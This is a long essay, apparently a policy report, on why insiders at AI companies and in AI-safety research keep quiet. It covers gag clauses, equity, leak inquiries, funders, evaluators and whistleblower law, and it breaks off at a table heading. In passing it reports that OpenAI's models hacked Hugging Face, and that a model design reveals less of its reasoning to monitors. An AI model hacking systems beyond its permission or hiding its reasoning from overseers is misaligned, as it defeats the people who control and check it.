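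The results will need careful reading because staff choose whether to take part. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and the most frightened may not dare to. The list of people who can take part also leaves out former employees. AIWI plans to keep out impostors partly through how it recruits people and partly by asking about details that only insiders would know. It promises "no metadata collection", yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably hesitate.

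### More than 1,100 staff who signed a letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One early copy has 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by the start of August. The signers say AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing frontier development.

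More than a thousand people publicly said that their own industry might lose control of its products, which at first sight is hard to reconcile with a frightened workforce. Some went further in the comments beside their names. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

But signing the letter carried very little risk, partly because so many people signed it together. Suppose a company is willing to lose five people to frighten the rest, and picks them at random from the signers. If ten staff have signed, each has a 50% chance of being fired. If 350 have signed, each has about a 1.4% chance. The company would also have to explain why it fired those five and kept the other 345. In practice it might choose the organisers or its least valued staff, so some signers would face more risk than others, but most would still be much safer than a lone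 critic.

A joint statement also changes what people know about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. An engineer who privately worried about the pace of AI might have thought her colleagues would find her odd. After July she could name hundreds who agreed, and so could her manager. She would learn from an anonymous poll that others share the worry, but not who they are or whether they would say so in front of the boss.

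American law gives some joint speech extra protection. The National Labor Relations Act covers protests and discussions about pay and working conditions, as Law360's *The Many Ways Private Employee Speech Is Protected* explains. But a letter about international AI policy may fall outside the Act, and employers who violate it by retaliating face no monetary penalties, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Shortchanged*, so the signers' numbers probably protected them more than the law did.

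The employees who signed also had support from their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the idea in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond. Sam Altman said in a podcast interview on the day of publication that the world might have to pace AI development, so an OpenAI researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive.

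The wording made signing easier still. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter does not call on any company to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises its drafting because people could support the preparations without agreeing on when to slow down or how grave the danger is. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed, preferring a planned approach to a panicked one, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

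Even so, most staff didn't sign. thezvi quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind together. One would expect this order if people sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. But Anthropic may also employ more people who were already worried, and the letter's organisers may have had better contacts there. The other 90% or more could have been afraid, unconvinced, busy or unaware of the letter.

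Reporting misconduct differs from signing the July letter in almost every respect. The tester would have to accuse her own company of hiding a particular result, and she might need confidential documents to prove it. Only five other people know enough to join her, and her chief executive won't be among the signers. For most people who signed the July letter, the risk p in the decision rule was close to zero, so their signatures show only that they thought signing was worth a little trouble. The signatures are almost no evidence of whether they would accept a 10% chance of losing their jobs.

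A letter signed by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees earlier in 2026, urging limits on military uses of AI, was a better test of courage. Their employers were reportedly negotiating a defence deal that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing something their own managers might want. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused officials of trying to divide the companies and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". Still, signing as a large group gave them some protection, and they disclosed no secrets.

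The July letter weakens one explanation of silence, that AI staff don't care. Many of them will speak about danger when doing so carries little risk and others are doing it too. But people can worry about the direction of a field without knowing of any misconduct, and most signers may have had nothing specific to report.

### How much of the silence is fear

The causal evidence strongly suggests that fear explains some of the silence. It can't explain all of it, since larger rewards and a greater concern for fairness also increase reporting. The estimate of 36.9% more complaints comes closest to measuring fear's share, but calculating that share would also require knowing how many people stay silent for each person who reports.

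Among the federal employees Dungan and colleagues studied, there were about 74 silent witnesses for every 100 who reported. If unsafe workplaces had the same ratio, and each extra complaint came from a different silent witness, removing the risk of dismissal would lead 37 of the 74, or half, to report. But Dungan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of people given the chance to blow the whistle did so. That is about 960 silent people for every 100 who reported, and 37 is less than 4% of 960. The same estimate could therefore mean that fear of dismissal explains half of the silence or hardly any of it, depending on how many witnesses stay silent.

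Both figures leave out fear of smaller punishments, which the AI insiders expected more than dismissal. They also count only people who would speak if the risk of dismissal disappeared and nothing else changed. More people are probably afraid, but some of them would see no point in reporting even without that risk.

No one knows what percentage of the people who stay silent at AI companies do so out of fear. Fear probably matters most for a person who is sure of her facts, cares about the outcome and knows someone who could act, because little else is holding her back. Someone who knows of no relevant law, and no regulator or colleague who would listen, might stay silent even with protection from retaliation, until she has somebody worth telling.

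## How contracts, secrecy and investigations silence people who were never punished

A tester who has someone worth telling may still not know whether her contract lets her tell them. If that doubt keeps her quiet, lawyers call it a chilling effect, meaning silence among people whom nobody has punished or threatened. The term comes from American free-speech law, where judges worry that a vague law will deter people from saying things it doesn't forbid.

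### Silence without a threat

Suppose the tester wants to tell an evaluator at METR that her company left the test out of its safety report, and she values doing so at $100,000. She thinks there is a 20% chance that her confidentiality agreement forbids it and, if it does, a 50% chance that the company will find out and she will lose $2 million in equity. Her expected loss is 20% × 50% × $2 million, or $200,000, so she says nothing.

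She wants to know what the agreement means. There is an 80% chance that the answer would free her to speak, so a reliable answer is worth $80,000 to her on average. But the obvious person to ask is a company lawyer, and asking would reveal that she has something to tell METR. If asking adds a 5% chance of losing the equity, it costs her $100,000 on average, so she doesn't ask either.

This company may never have punished a critic, and she thinks its lawyer would probably have told her to go ahead. She stays silent because the rule is unclear, the possible loss is large and she can't ask about the rule without revealing herself. Changing any one of these could be enough for her to speak. If she had only $500,000 at stake, her expected loss would fall to $50,000 and she would speak without asking anyone.

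A private lawyer would keep her question secret and charge far less than $80,000. But if the wording is vague, the lawyer may only be able to answer "probably", and cannot tell her how her managers would treat her afterwards.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's old exit paperwork clearly stated what it forbade, but former staff had to guess whether the company would enforce it. The termination letter told anyone with vested equity to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) within 60 days to keep that equity. The accompanying agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for life. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the May 2024 Vox article that made it public, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In return, they received only equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian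 employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to take back the equity "egregious and unusual".

The ban on mentioning the agreement made it hard to discover. Someone who had signed couldn't warn a colleague who was about to leave, or tell a journalist why she had no comment. When former employees said nothing bad about OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed the agreement.

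Only someone who hadn't signed could safely reveal the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, disclosed his refusal on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. AIWI credits his statement with starting the conversations that led a group of insiders to organise.

Piper's Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), drew an apology from Sam Altman within about a day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed the termination letter, and Altman's signature was on April 2023 incorporation documents for the company that held the equity.

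Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov made the declaration in support of a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he was working for Anthropic, a competitor.

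OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also said it would drop such bans from its standard exit paperwork.

If Altman is right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, a survey of former staff would have found no retaliation of this kind. But the people who signed could still have reasonably taken the threat seriously. With $2 million at stake, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000, which is a lot to give up to criticise a former employer. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have spoken. Seven former OpenAI employees, two of them anonymous, signed an open letter about AI risks less than three weeks after the article appeared. That suggests some had been holding back, although the press attention and Kokotajlo's example would have encouraged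 them even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

In a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, employees alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any payment the government might offer for a tip. Employees who asked for consent would reveal that they planned to make a report and what it was about. Giving up the payment would remove one of the few financial reasons to take the risk. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, which are reports for which the law forbids retaliation.

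Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements in some of its severance deals. In a 2024 statement, it said it was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. This was a large concession, but former staff still had to guess what Anthropic would count as a safety concern. Someone who thought the company's executives were dishonest about money, for instance, might not have felt free to say so.

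### A lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

Employment contracts are rarely public, so outsiders usually learn their terms when somebody leaves. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could never criticise Google again. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, who had resigned for similar reasons, posted the clause the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch says that he formally complained about it in September and that nothing changed.

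Current staff in Britain then read their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The clause can't have frightened people who didn't know about it, so the publicity may at first have made some of them more cautious. But it also prompted dozens of employees to argue about the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". The two who spoke to *The Washington Post* did so anonymously because they feared action from the company, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

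On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer restricted criticism after they leave. Existing contracts did not change, and the new ones still restricted criticism during employment.

Staff also want Google to amend the existing contracts, and they have a point. An executive's internal message may not reassure someone who leaves in five years, when other people run the company and may have forgotten the promise. British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure. One employee concluded that if Google can't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Lawyers may simply have copied a standard clause that nobody thought about again, but it would deter a cautious employee just as much.

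### Shares that staff have not earned or cannot sell

OpenAI needed an unusual contract to threaten vested equity. Unvested equity is much easier to take away, because employees normally lose it when they leave, whatever the reason. If a company fires an engineer with $2 million in shares due to vest over the next two years, she loses those shares, and the company doesn't have to invoke any clause about criticism. To recover them, she would probably have to show that the dismissal was unlawful.

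Vested shares in a private company are also of limited use if the holder can't sell them. In October 2025 OpenAI let staff sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors. About 600 current and former employees took part and received an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, a Czech article based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI capped each person's sales at $30 million, up from $10 million in earlier sales, and people in their first two years at the company couldn't sell any shares.

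A company that sets the terms of a share sale could in principle exclude critics. Former employees took part in this sale, so leaving OpenAI did not by itself shut people out. But someone deciding whether to criticise the company can't know the terms of the next sale, or whether there will be one. Missing a sale can leave an employee better or worse off. OpenAI's estimated value rose from about $500 billion that autumn to $852 billion the following March, so an employee who had to wait probably gained on paper. But many technology workers around the year 2000 saw their shares collapse in value before they could sell.

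Jacob Coxon chose to give up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest. If he had kept quiet for two more months, he would have left with Anthropic equity.

Jacob Coxon's warning became more credible when he gave up his financial stake in Anthropic. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but that hardly undermines him, because he criticised OpenAI too. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly", a criticism that would lead anyone who took it seriously to value his OpenAI shares less.

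Coxon's case shows that a financial loss doesn't silence everyone, but it is weaker evidence that other insiders could do the same. The amount he gave up isn't public, and his OpenAI shares may have made the loss easier to bear. He also didn't need confidential documents. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about the future effects of the pressure to race. The tester, by contrast, would have to reveal a specific result that her company had chosen to leave out.

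Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger did not resign, and evidently thought he could say this and keep his job. A junior researcher who read the exchange might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would be as tolerant of her.

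### The Right to Warn letter

Companies can give up non-disparagement agreements fairly easily, but they need some non-disclosure agreements, which forbid revealing confidential information. The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* deals with both. Its thirteen signers include Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

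The signers argue that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public doesn't. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. Employees could warn the public, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies "that may be failing to address these issues". Some of the signers say they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" because of what has happened to others in the industry.

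The list of names is slight evidence of that fear. Of the five signers who still worked at one of the two companies, the four at OpenAI withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his. Only two of the eight who had left were anonymous. These numbers are far too small to measure anything, but they fit the idea that people with a current job to lose are more cautious.

The first of the letter's four requests is that companies stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and that they not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase seems broad enough to cover blocking a critic from selling her shares, but it doesn't cover unvested equity.

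The second request is for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signers want the anonymity to be verifiable, presumably because an employee who distrusts her company won't rely on its promise not to identify her.

Third, they ask companies to let current and former staff raise concerns about risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Many useful warnings, including the tester's, would meet that condition.

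The fourth request, the most contentious, asks companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signers accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they want staff to remain free to go to the public.

A company could object that this leaves each employee to decide when a process has failed. Someone who fails to persuade the board may sincerely believe that the directors ignored her, when they had listened and disagreed. But without the fourth request, a company could set up a process that accepts every report and acts on none. An independent organisation that had seen the report could perhaps judge whether the board had dealt with it, though the company would have to trust that organisation with its secrets.

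### What bystanders learn from a leak inquiry

Staff also learn what is dangerous by seeing whom their company investigates. OpenAI fired two people, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, as a result of its 2024 leak inquiry, and it was unclear at the time what the company thought they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The September 2026 inquiry, which included phone checks, led to three more dismissals.

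An employee talks to an outside researcher, uses disappearing messages, argues with executives about safety and then loses her job. Colleagues who don't know which of these was the offence may avoid all of them, including contact with outsiders that their own jobs require. If they knew the company had fired her for giving away a secret design, they would only need to avoid doing that. A fair investigation can discourage colleagues in this way as easily as an unfair one, because they can't see the evidence in either case.

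The dismissed researchers say this is already happening, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Tomek Korbak told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Hindustan Times carried, that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Jasmine Wang wrote that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

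In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that it generally keeps individual employment matters private and promises to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. But that promise will reassure staff only if they can tell what OpenAI regards as a good-faith mistake, which is difficult when the company says almost nothing about the mistakes it punished.

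Leak inquiries are also likely to focus on safety staff. Suppose 200 employees know about a secret design, one of them leaked it, and 20 of the 200 regularly talk to outside safety groups. Investigators might sensibly start with those 20. If all 200 are equally likely to be the leaker, there is a 90% chance that all 20 are innocent. Even if each of the 20 is five times as likely to be the leaker as each of the other 180, there is still a 64% chance that all 20 are innocent. Safety researchers will notice that investigators ask to see their phones first, even if the investigators have nothing against safety research.

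A search for a leak can also expose other things on the tester's phone, which might include messages to a lawyer or a draft complaint to a regulator. If she keeps them, a later search could reveal that she is a whistleblower, but if she sets them to delete automatically, investigators may treat the deletion as evidence that she had something to hide. Because both choices are risky, she may well decide not to write to anyone.

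### Protecting designs without silencing people

AI companies do face spies and thieves. Weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, a Saudi national was arrested on suspicion of bugging one of the company's meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal. The most valuable targets are a model's weights, the numbers produced by very expensive training. Anyone who copied them would have a working model and could try to remove its safeguards.

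Staff can't give away a model's weights in conversation, because they are enormous files, so a company can protect them mainly by controlling who can copy them. Designs are harder to guard, because an engineer can remember the central idea and a competitor may learn a lot just from hearing that a certain approach worked. To protect a design, a company has to restrict what people say.

Some secrecy also serves safety. When The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the report confused. But he worried that the report might start a race across the industry to build models that nobody can monitor. The three dismissed researchers also thought the article did harm, so people who disagree about much else can agree that some leaks make AI more dangerous.

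These arguments support non-disclosure agreements but not non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. A company may want to protect its reputation, but that is unrelated to preventing theft.

The need to protect trade secrets doesn't justify treating everything inside an AI company as equally secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, which another organisation could use to replicate a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give nobody a competitive advantage. If companies drew the same line in their contracts and gave examples, a tester would know that she could disclose a missing test but not the training method behind the model. There would still be hard cases, but fewer people would have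 to guess what they could disclose.

When it remains unclear what the rules allow, an employee needs someone outside the company's management who can tell her without revealing to the company who asked. The company could publish the answers so that others wouldn't need to ask. In leak inquiries, an outside reviewer could similarly search an employee's phone and pass on only what concerned the suspected leak, much as American prosecutors use separate "filter teams" to keep investigators from reading a suspect's messages to her lawyer. The employee would still have to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer would have no power to fire her.

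Anthropic's arrangement with METR, with its exception for model architectures, comes close to a narrow rule of this kind. Anthropic says that architectures have a high risk of leaking, and the exception seems reasonable when the danger is something a model did in a test. But the exception works badly when the architecture itself is the danger, as with the designs that Mikita Balesni feared would hide a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with that worry apparently couldn't explain it to a METR evaluator in the same office.

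The company would have to let at least a few vetted outsiders, perhaps evaluators or government officials, hear about designs. Each of them could leak the information, but many employees already know the same secrets, so a few more people would probably add little to the risk.

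## Fear in small research organisations and among grantees

Much AI safety research comes from nonprofits with a dozen staff, or from individuals who live on grants. These researchers may fear retaliation for criticism even though they usually have no vested equity and many have never signed an agreement that forbids it. A critic's manager may also be her friend and the referee for her next job, and she may depend on a few funders who all know one another.

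### Few funders, and references nobody writes down

Suppose the tester has left her company to do independent research. Five foundations fund work like hers, and each accepts 20% of applications. If they decide independently, she has a 67% chance of getting at least one grant. If she criticises one foundation and it never funds her again, her chance falls to 59%, which she might well accept. But if the five grantmakers talk to one another and all turn against her, her chance falls to zero. The harm to her depends less on how vindictive any one foundation is than on how much the foundations share opinions with one another.

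*Doing EA Better* (2023) is a critique of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that funds much of the research on threats to humanity, including AI. It says a few closely connected bodies provide most of the money, and that someone who admits to unorthodox views in an application to one of them may never get a grant from any of the others. About ten members of the movement wrote it anonymously. Most of them held insecure jobs that depended on grants, or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

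Opinions about people spread in a similar way. Ben Pace used to help decide who could work from the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace for people in the field. In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) says he would ask people he trusted about an applicant, and that many gave surprisingly honest answers. Honest answers help an office keep out people who mistreat others, but the office may also ask a critic's former boss.

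### Warnings about money

In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper criticising the usual methods for studying existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Their post about the experience, *Democratising Risk* (2021), says that more than 20 people reviewed the paper and that it went through 28 versions. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop them publishing it. They warned privately that criticising the movement's central figures would cut off money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, which dominated the field at the time. Cremer and Kemp say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Others thanked them but asked not to be named.

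Cremer and Kemp write that they don't know whether the warnings were justified, and they don't name any grant they lost in their post. Several funders replied in public. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, offered to look for money for critics. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that criticism like theirs would not be a "black mark" in any decision he made. Another commenter said whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

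The warnings came from colleagues, and the funders denied them. The senior scholars may have misjudged the funders, or they may have known something that funders wouldn't say in public. They also had a reason to be too cautious, because many people lose their jobs if an institute loses its main grant, while leaving a paper unpublished does it little harm. A junior researcher who has never met a grantmaker learns what funders will tolerate mostly from colleagues like these, and may hear a more alarming account than the funders would give.

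*Doing EA Better* accepts that the funders were sincere but still advises against relying on them. Its authors, who post as ConcernedEAs, had seen few unorthodox projects get money. They had also seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not "value-aligned", which ConcernedEAs take to mean committed to the movement's standard views. They later said they would probably stay anonymous until "costly signals" showed that critics were safe. A funder could send such a signal by giving a known critic several years' money in advance, which she would keep whatever she wrote next.

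One researcher who thought the movement unusually open to criticism asked which critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious consequences. The authors answered that there are few examples because fear stops people from publishing such criticism. That may be true, but then the shortage of examples can't support either side. The number of pseudonyms is also inconclusive. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter says "all we have is anecdotes and vibes", and another points out that almost everyone uses a pseudonym on some other forums.

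### Weak work and unwelcome work

A funder that turns down a critic may think her work is bad. *Doing EA Better* describes an essay, submitted to a contest for criticism of the movement, that warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. The essay didn't win a prize, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, later collapsed. The judges may have missed an important warning, but they didn't punish the author by not choosing the essay.

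The comments under Cremer and Kemp's post contain a long debate about when researchers should lose funding for poor arguments. A commenter called Rubi thought the paper was poorly argued. Rubi didn't want its authors to lose funding over it, but said that people who consistently make bad arguments eventually should. Another commenter replied that funders shouldn't require researchers to agree with them.

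Most people would probably accept both principles. They conflict in practice because a grantmaker who disagrees with an argument usually also thinks it is weak. She has few results to check it against, because the field studies disasters that haven't happened. One commenter gave the example of a foundation that funds only people who care about animals, which seems reasonable. But if its staff judge whether applicants care by their overall impression of the applicants' research, they may end up requiring them to agree with the foundation's conclusions about how to help animals.

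As with a dismissal, the test for retaliation is whether the funder treated similar work by other people the same way. Applying this test requires the critic's application, the reviewers' notes and comparable applications, but the critic usually has only her own application.

A critic who applies for a grant can't infer much from a rejection about whether the funder is retaliating, because most applicants are rejected. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a foundation rejects every critic, and an 80% chance that it is fair and rejects 80% of all applicants. One rejection raises her estimate that it rejects every critic from 20% to only 24%. Even if she could treat each rejection as independent evidence, it would take seven to bring the estimate above 50%, and by then she should also consider that her proposals may be weak.

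Losing an existing grant is stronger evidence of retaliation. If a fair foundation renews 90% of its grants and this one refuses to renew hers after she criticises it, the estimated chance that it retaliates against critics rises from 20% to 71%. This assumes her work was as good as other grantees'. If the foundation had funded the criticism and thought it was poor work, the refusal would be much weaker evidence.

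### When colleagues are also friends and housemates

Leverage Research was a nonprofit whose staff spent much of their time trying to improve their own psychology. In an account published in October 2021, former member Zoe Curzi wrote that trainers did "vulnerable, deep psychological work" with people they also lived with, made funding decisions about or relied on as friends. Someone who complained about such a trainer could lose her income, her home and her closest friends, and the trainer would already know a lot about her weaknesses.

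Curzi said she had feared the response if she spoke. She also said that Leverage had been so good at convincing her she was wrong that she needed years to trust her own judgement again. She described an unofficial agreement that people signed when they left, promising not to speak badly of the organisation, and this may have added to her fear.

A few days later, Jessica Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She had been a researcher from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, and had attended events around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques. She wrote that she had stayed quiet largely out of fear, and that Curzi's post and its friendly reception made it easier to speak. Nobody had pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but most of her social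 life was in the same community, and she was afraid that people would call her crazy and push her aside. She had even imagined an executive assassinating her. She wrote that she would have bet heavily against that, but that she feared other responses.

Taylor also feared that speaking would do harm. According to her post, people told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. They discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing it might make AI come sooner. MIRI also told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. A person who believes that an essay could help destroy the world may stay silent out of conscience, and a promise not to punish her won't change that. She might need someone she trusts to tell her which subjects are dangerous, but asking could mean discussing a subject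 she thinks she must not mention.

Someone replying from MIRI's side said that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but hesitated to comment at all, in case people concluded that they couldn't criticise a former employer without the employer arguing back. Taylor had described her mental breakdown in 2017 and connected it with the atmosphere around the two organisations. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, was much more critical of her account. He instead blamed the influence of a former head of MIRI, who disputes this.

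In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor writes that her first post had a score above 200 from readers' votes before Alexander commented. The score then fell to 61, while his comment reached 382. Alexander was offering facts he thought readers needed, and no one need have meant to punish Taylor. But anyone with a similar story could see that strangers might spend weeks debating their sanity.

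Taylor doesn't report that MIRI punished her for the post, and nobody can know what it would have done if she had spoken in 2017. Her wider claim, that most of what went wrong at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR, remains disputed. She concedes that many of the people involved didn't work for MIRI or CFAR. One commenter, who was close to someone with experience of both CFAR and Leverage, was confident that the psychological harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind.

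### Nonlinear and its former employees

Nonlinear is a small organisation that helps start projects on existential risk. In 2022 two employees, whom Pace calls Alice and Chloe, travelled the world with its three founders and lived in the same rented houses. Nonlinear covered their living costs and paid them about $1,000 a month. Alice had €700 in the bank when she quit.

The two women wouldn't give a warning in public, and Pace first heard about them through the same informal network that can ruin a critic's reputation. When Nonlinear's Kat Woods applied to visit the Lightcone Offices, someone he consulted said that former employees felt exploited but were too afraid of retaliation to come forward. He let Woods visit because a rule of banning people on vague anonymous reports would be easy to abuse. After a second person gave him a similar warning, he spent 100 to 200 hours investigating.

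Pace concluded that their fears were sincere and justified, and that they had faced implicit and explicit threats of retaliation. Several people told him that Emerson Spartz, another founder, boasted to staff and visitors about intimidating opponents in business disputes. Spartz denies making some of these remarks. Woods told Pace she expected that she and her employees would not say bad things about each other. Alice says the founders disparaged Chloe after she quit, although they had mostly praised her before.

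The founders told Pace that Alice was a liar and that they were terrified of what her false accusations could do to them. Their fear had some basis, because a small nonprofit can lose its funders and recruits over an accusation that no court examines. Pace had warned readers that he had searched for negative information rather than a balanced picture. He paid the two women $5,000 each of his own money for their time and courage.

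Spartz later complained that many readers took Pace's short summary of Nonlinear's position for its whole response, although Nonlinear disputed at least 85 of his claims. In December 2023 Nonlinear published a long reply. It denied that the founders had advised Alice not to spend time with her family, but described one occasion when they suggested she put off a family visit to spend time with their guests. It also gave evidence that they had encouraged her to see her family at other times. Pace responded that he was checking the two or three points that most contradicted his post.

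It is unknown whether the founders would have carried out any threat. Many of the smaller disputes are also hard to settle, partly because the organisation kept few records. Pace says it did very little accounting and that the two women were not legally employed. An employee fired by a large company can ask a court to order the release of personnel files, but in a shared house the evidence may be a few text messages and the memories of people who have fallen out.

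### Evaluators that need permission

A group that tests a developer's models needs the company's permission to run its next test, so it has a reason to soften its criticism even if the company has never complained.

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious flaw and thinks a blunt report would lower its chance of getting access next year from 90% to 70%. If it expects to find three more serious flaws with access, a blunt report means it would find 0.6 fewer on average. Softening the wording then seems responsible, as long as careful readers would still understand the report. But if the evaluator reasoned this way every year, outsiders would eventually be unable to tell whether a mild report described a small flaw or a large one.

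An evaluator that depends on an AI company for access has a reason to discourage its own staff from criticising that company, even if nobody at the evaluator is corrupt. A junior employee who thinks a draft is too gentle would have to argue with colleagues who care about safety as much as she does, and who can point out that they might all lose access if she is blunt.

Some pressures favour criticism. A developer invites outside testers partly because their approval persuades the public, and approval from a group that never criticises anyone is not very convincing. An evaluator that works with several developers also has less to lose by annoying one of them.

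### Grantees, fellows and volunteers in employment law

American laws against retaliation mostly protect employees. California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against employees, but a foundation does not normally employ its grantees. The foundation can usually decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. Genuine unpaid volunteers usually fall outside the law too.

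Whether a fellow is an employee depends on what she does. California law generally treats a person who is paid for work as an employee unless whoever hired her can show otherwise. Someone with a stipend, a supervisor and set duties may therefore be an employee even if her offer letter calls her a fellow, while someone who receives a stipend to pursue her own project probably isn't.

A separate federal law protects employees of organisations that receive federal grants, but money from a private foundation doesn't bring that protection. A much broader provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. That provision could cover a grantee who talks to the FBI but not one who writes a critical forum post, and enforcing it would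 depend on a prosecutor.

The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, and the self-employed as well as employees. The self-employed may include some grantees. The directive also forbids some of the punishments that people in a small field fear most, such as bad references and blacklisting across an industry. But it applies only to reports about breaches of EU law in certain areas. A grantee who says that her funder's research strategy is a waste of money hasn't reported a breach of law, so the directive wouldn't protect her even if she were the funder's employee.

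## Which disclosures the law protects

When an employee of an AI company reports a danger, their legal protection can depend heavily on whether they work on safety incidents or on whom they tell. Few insiders will know these details when they decide whether to speak.

The table compares whom the main laws protect, what those people may report and to whom, how sure they have to be, and what they can get if their employer retaliates. The last row is a bill that Congress has not passed.

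| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Main remedies |
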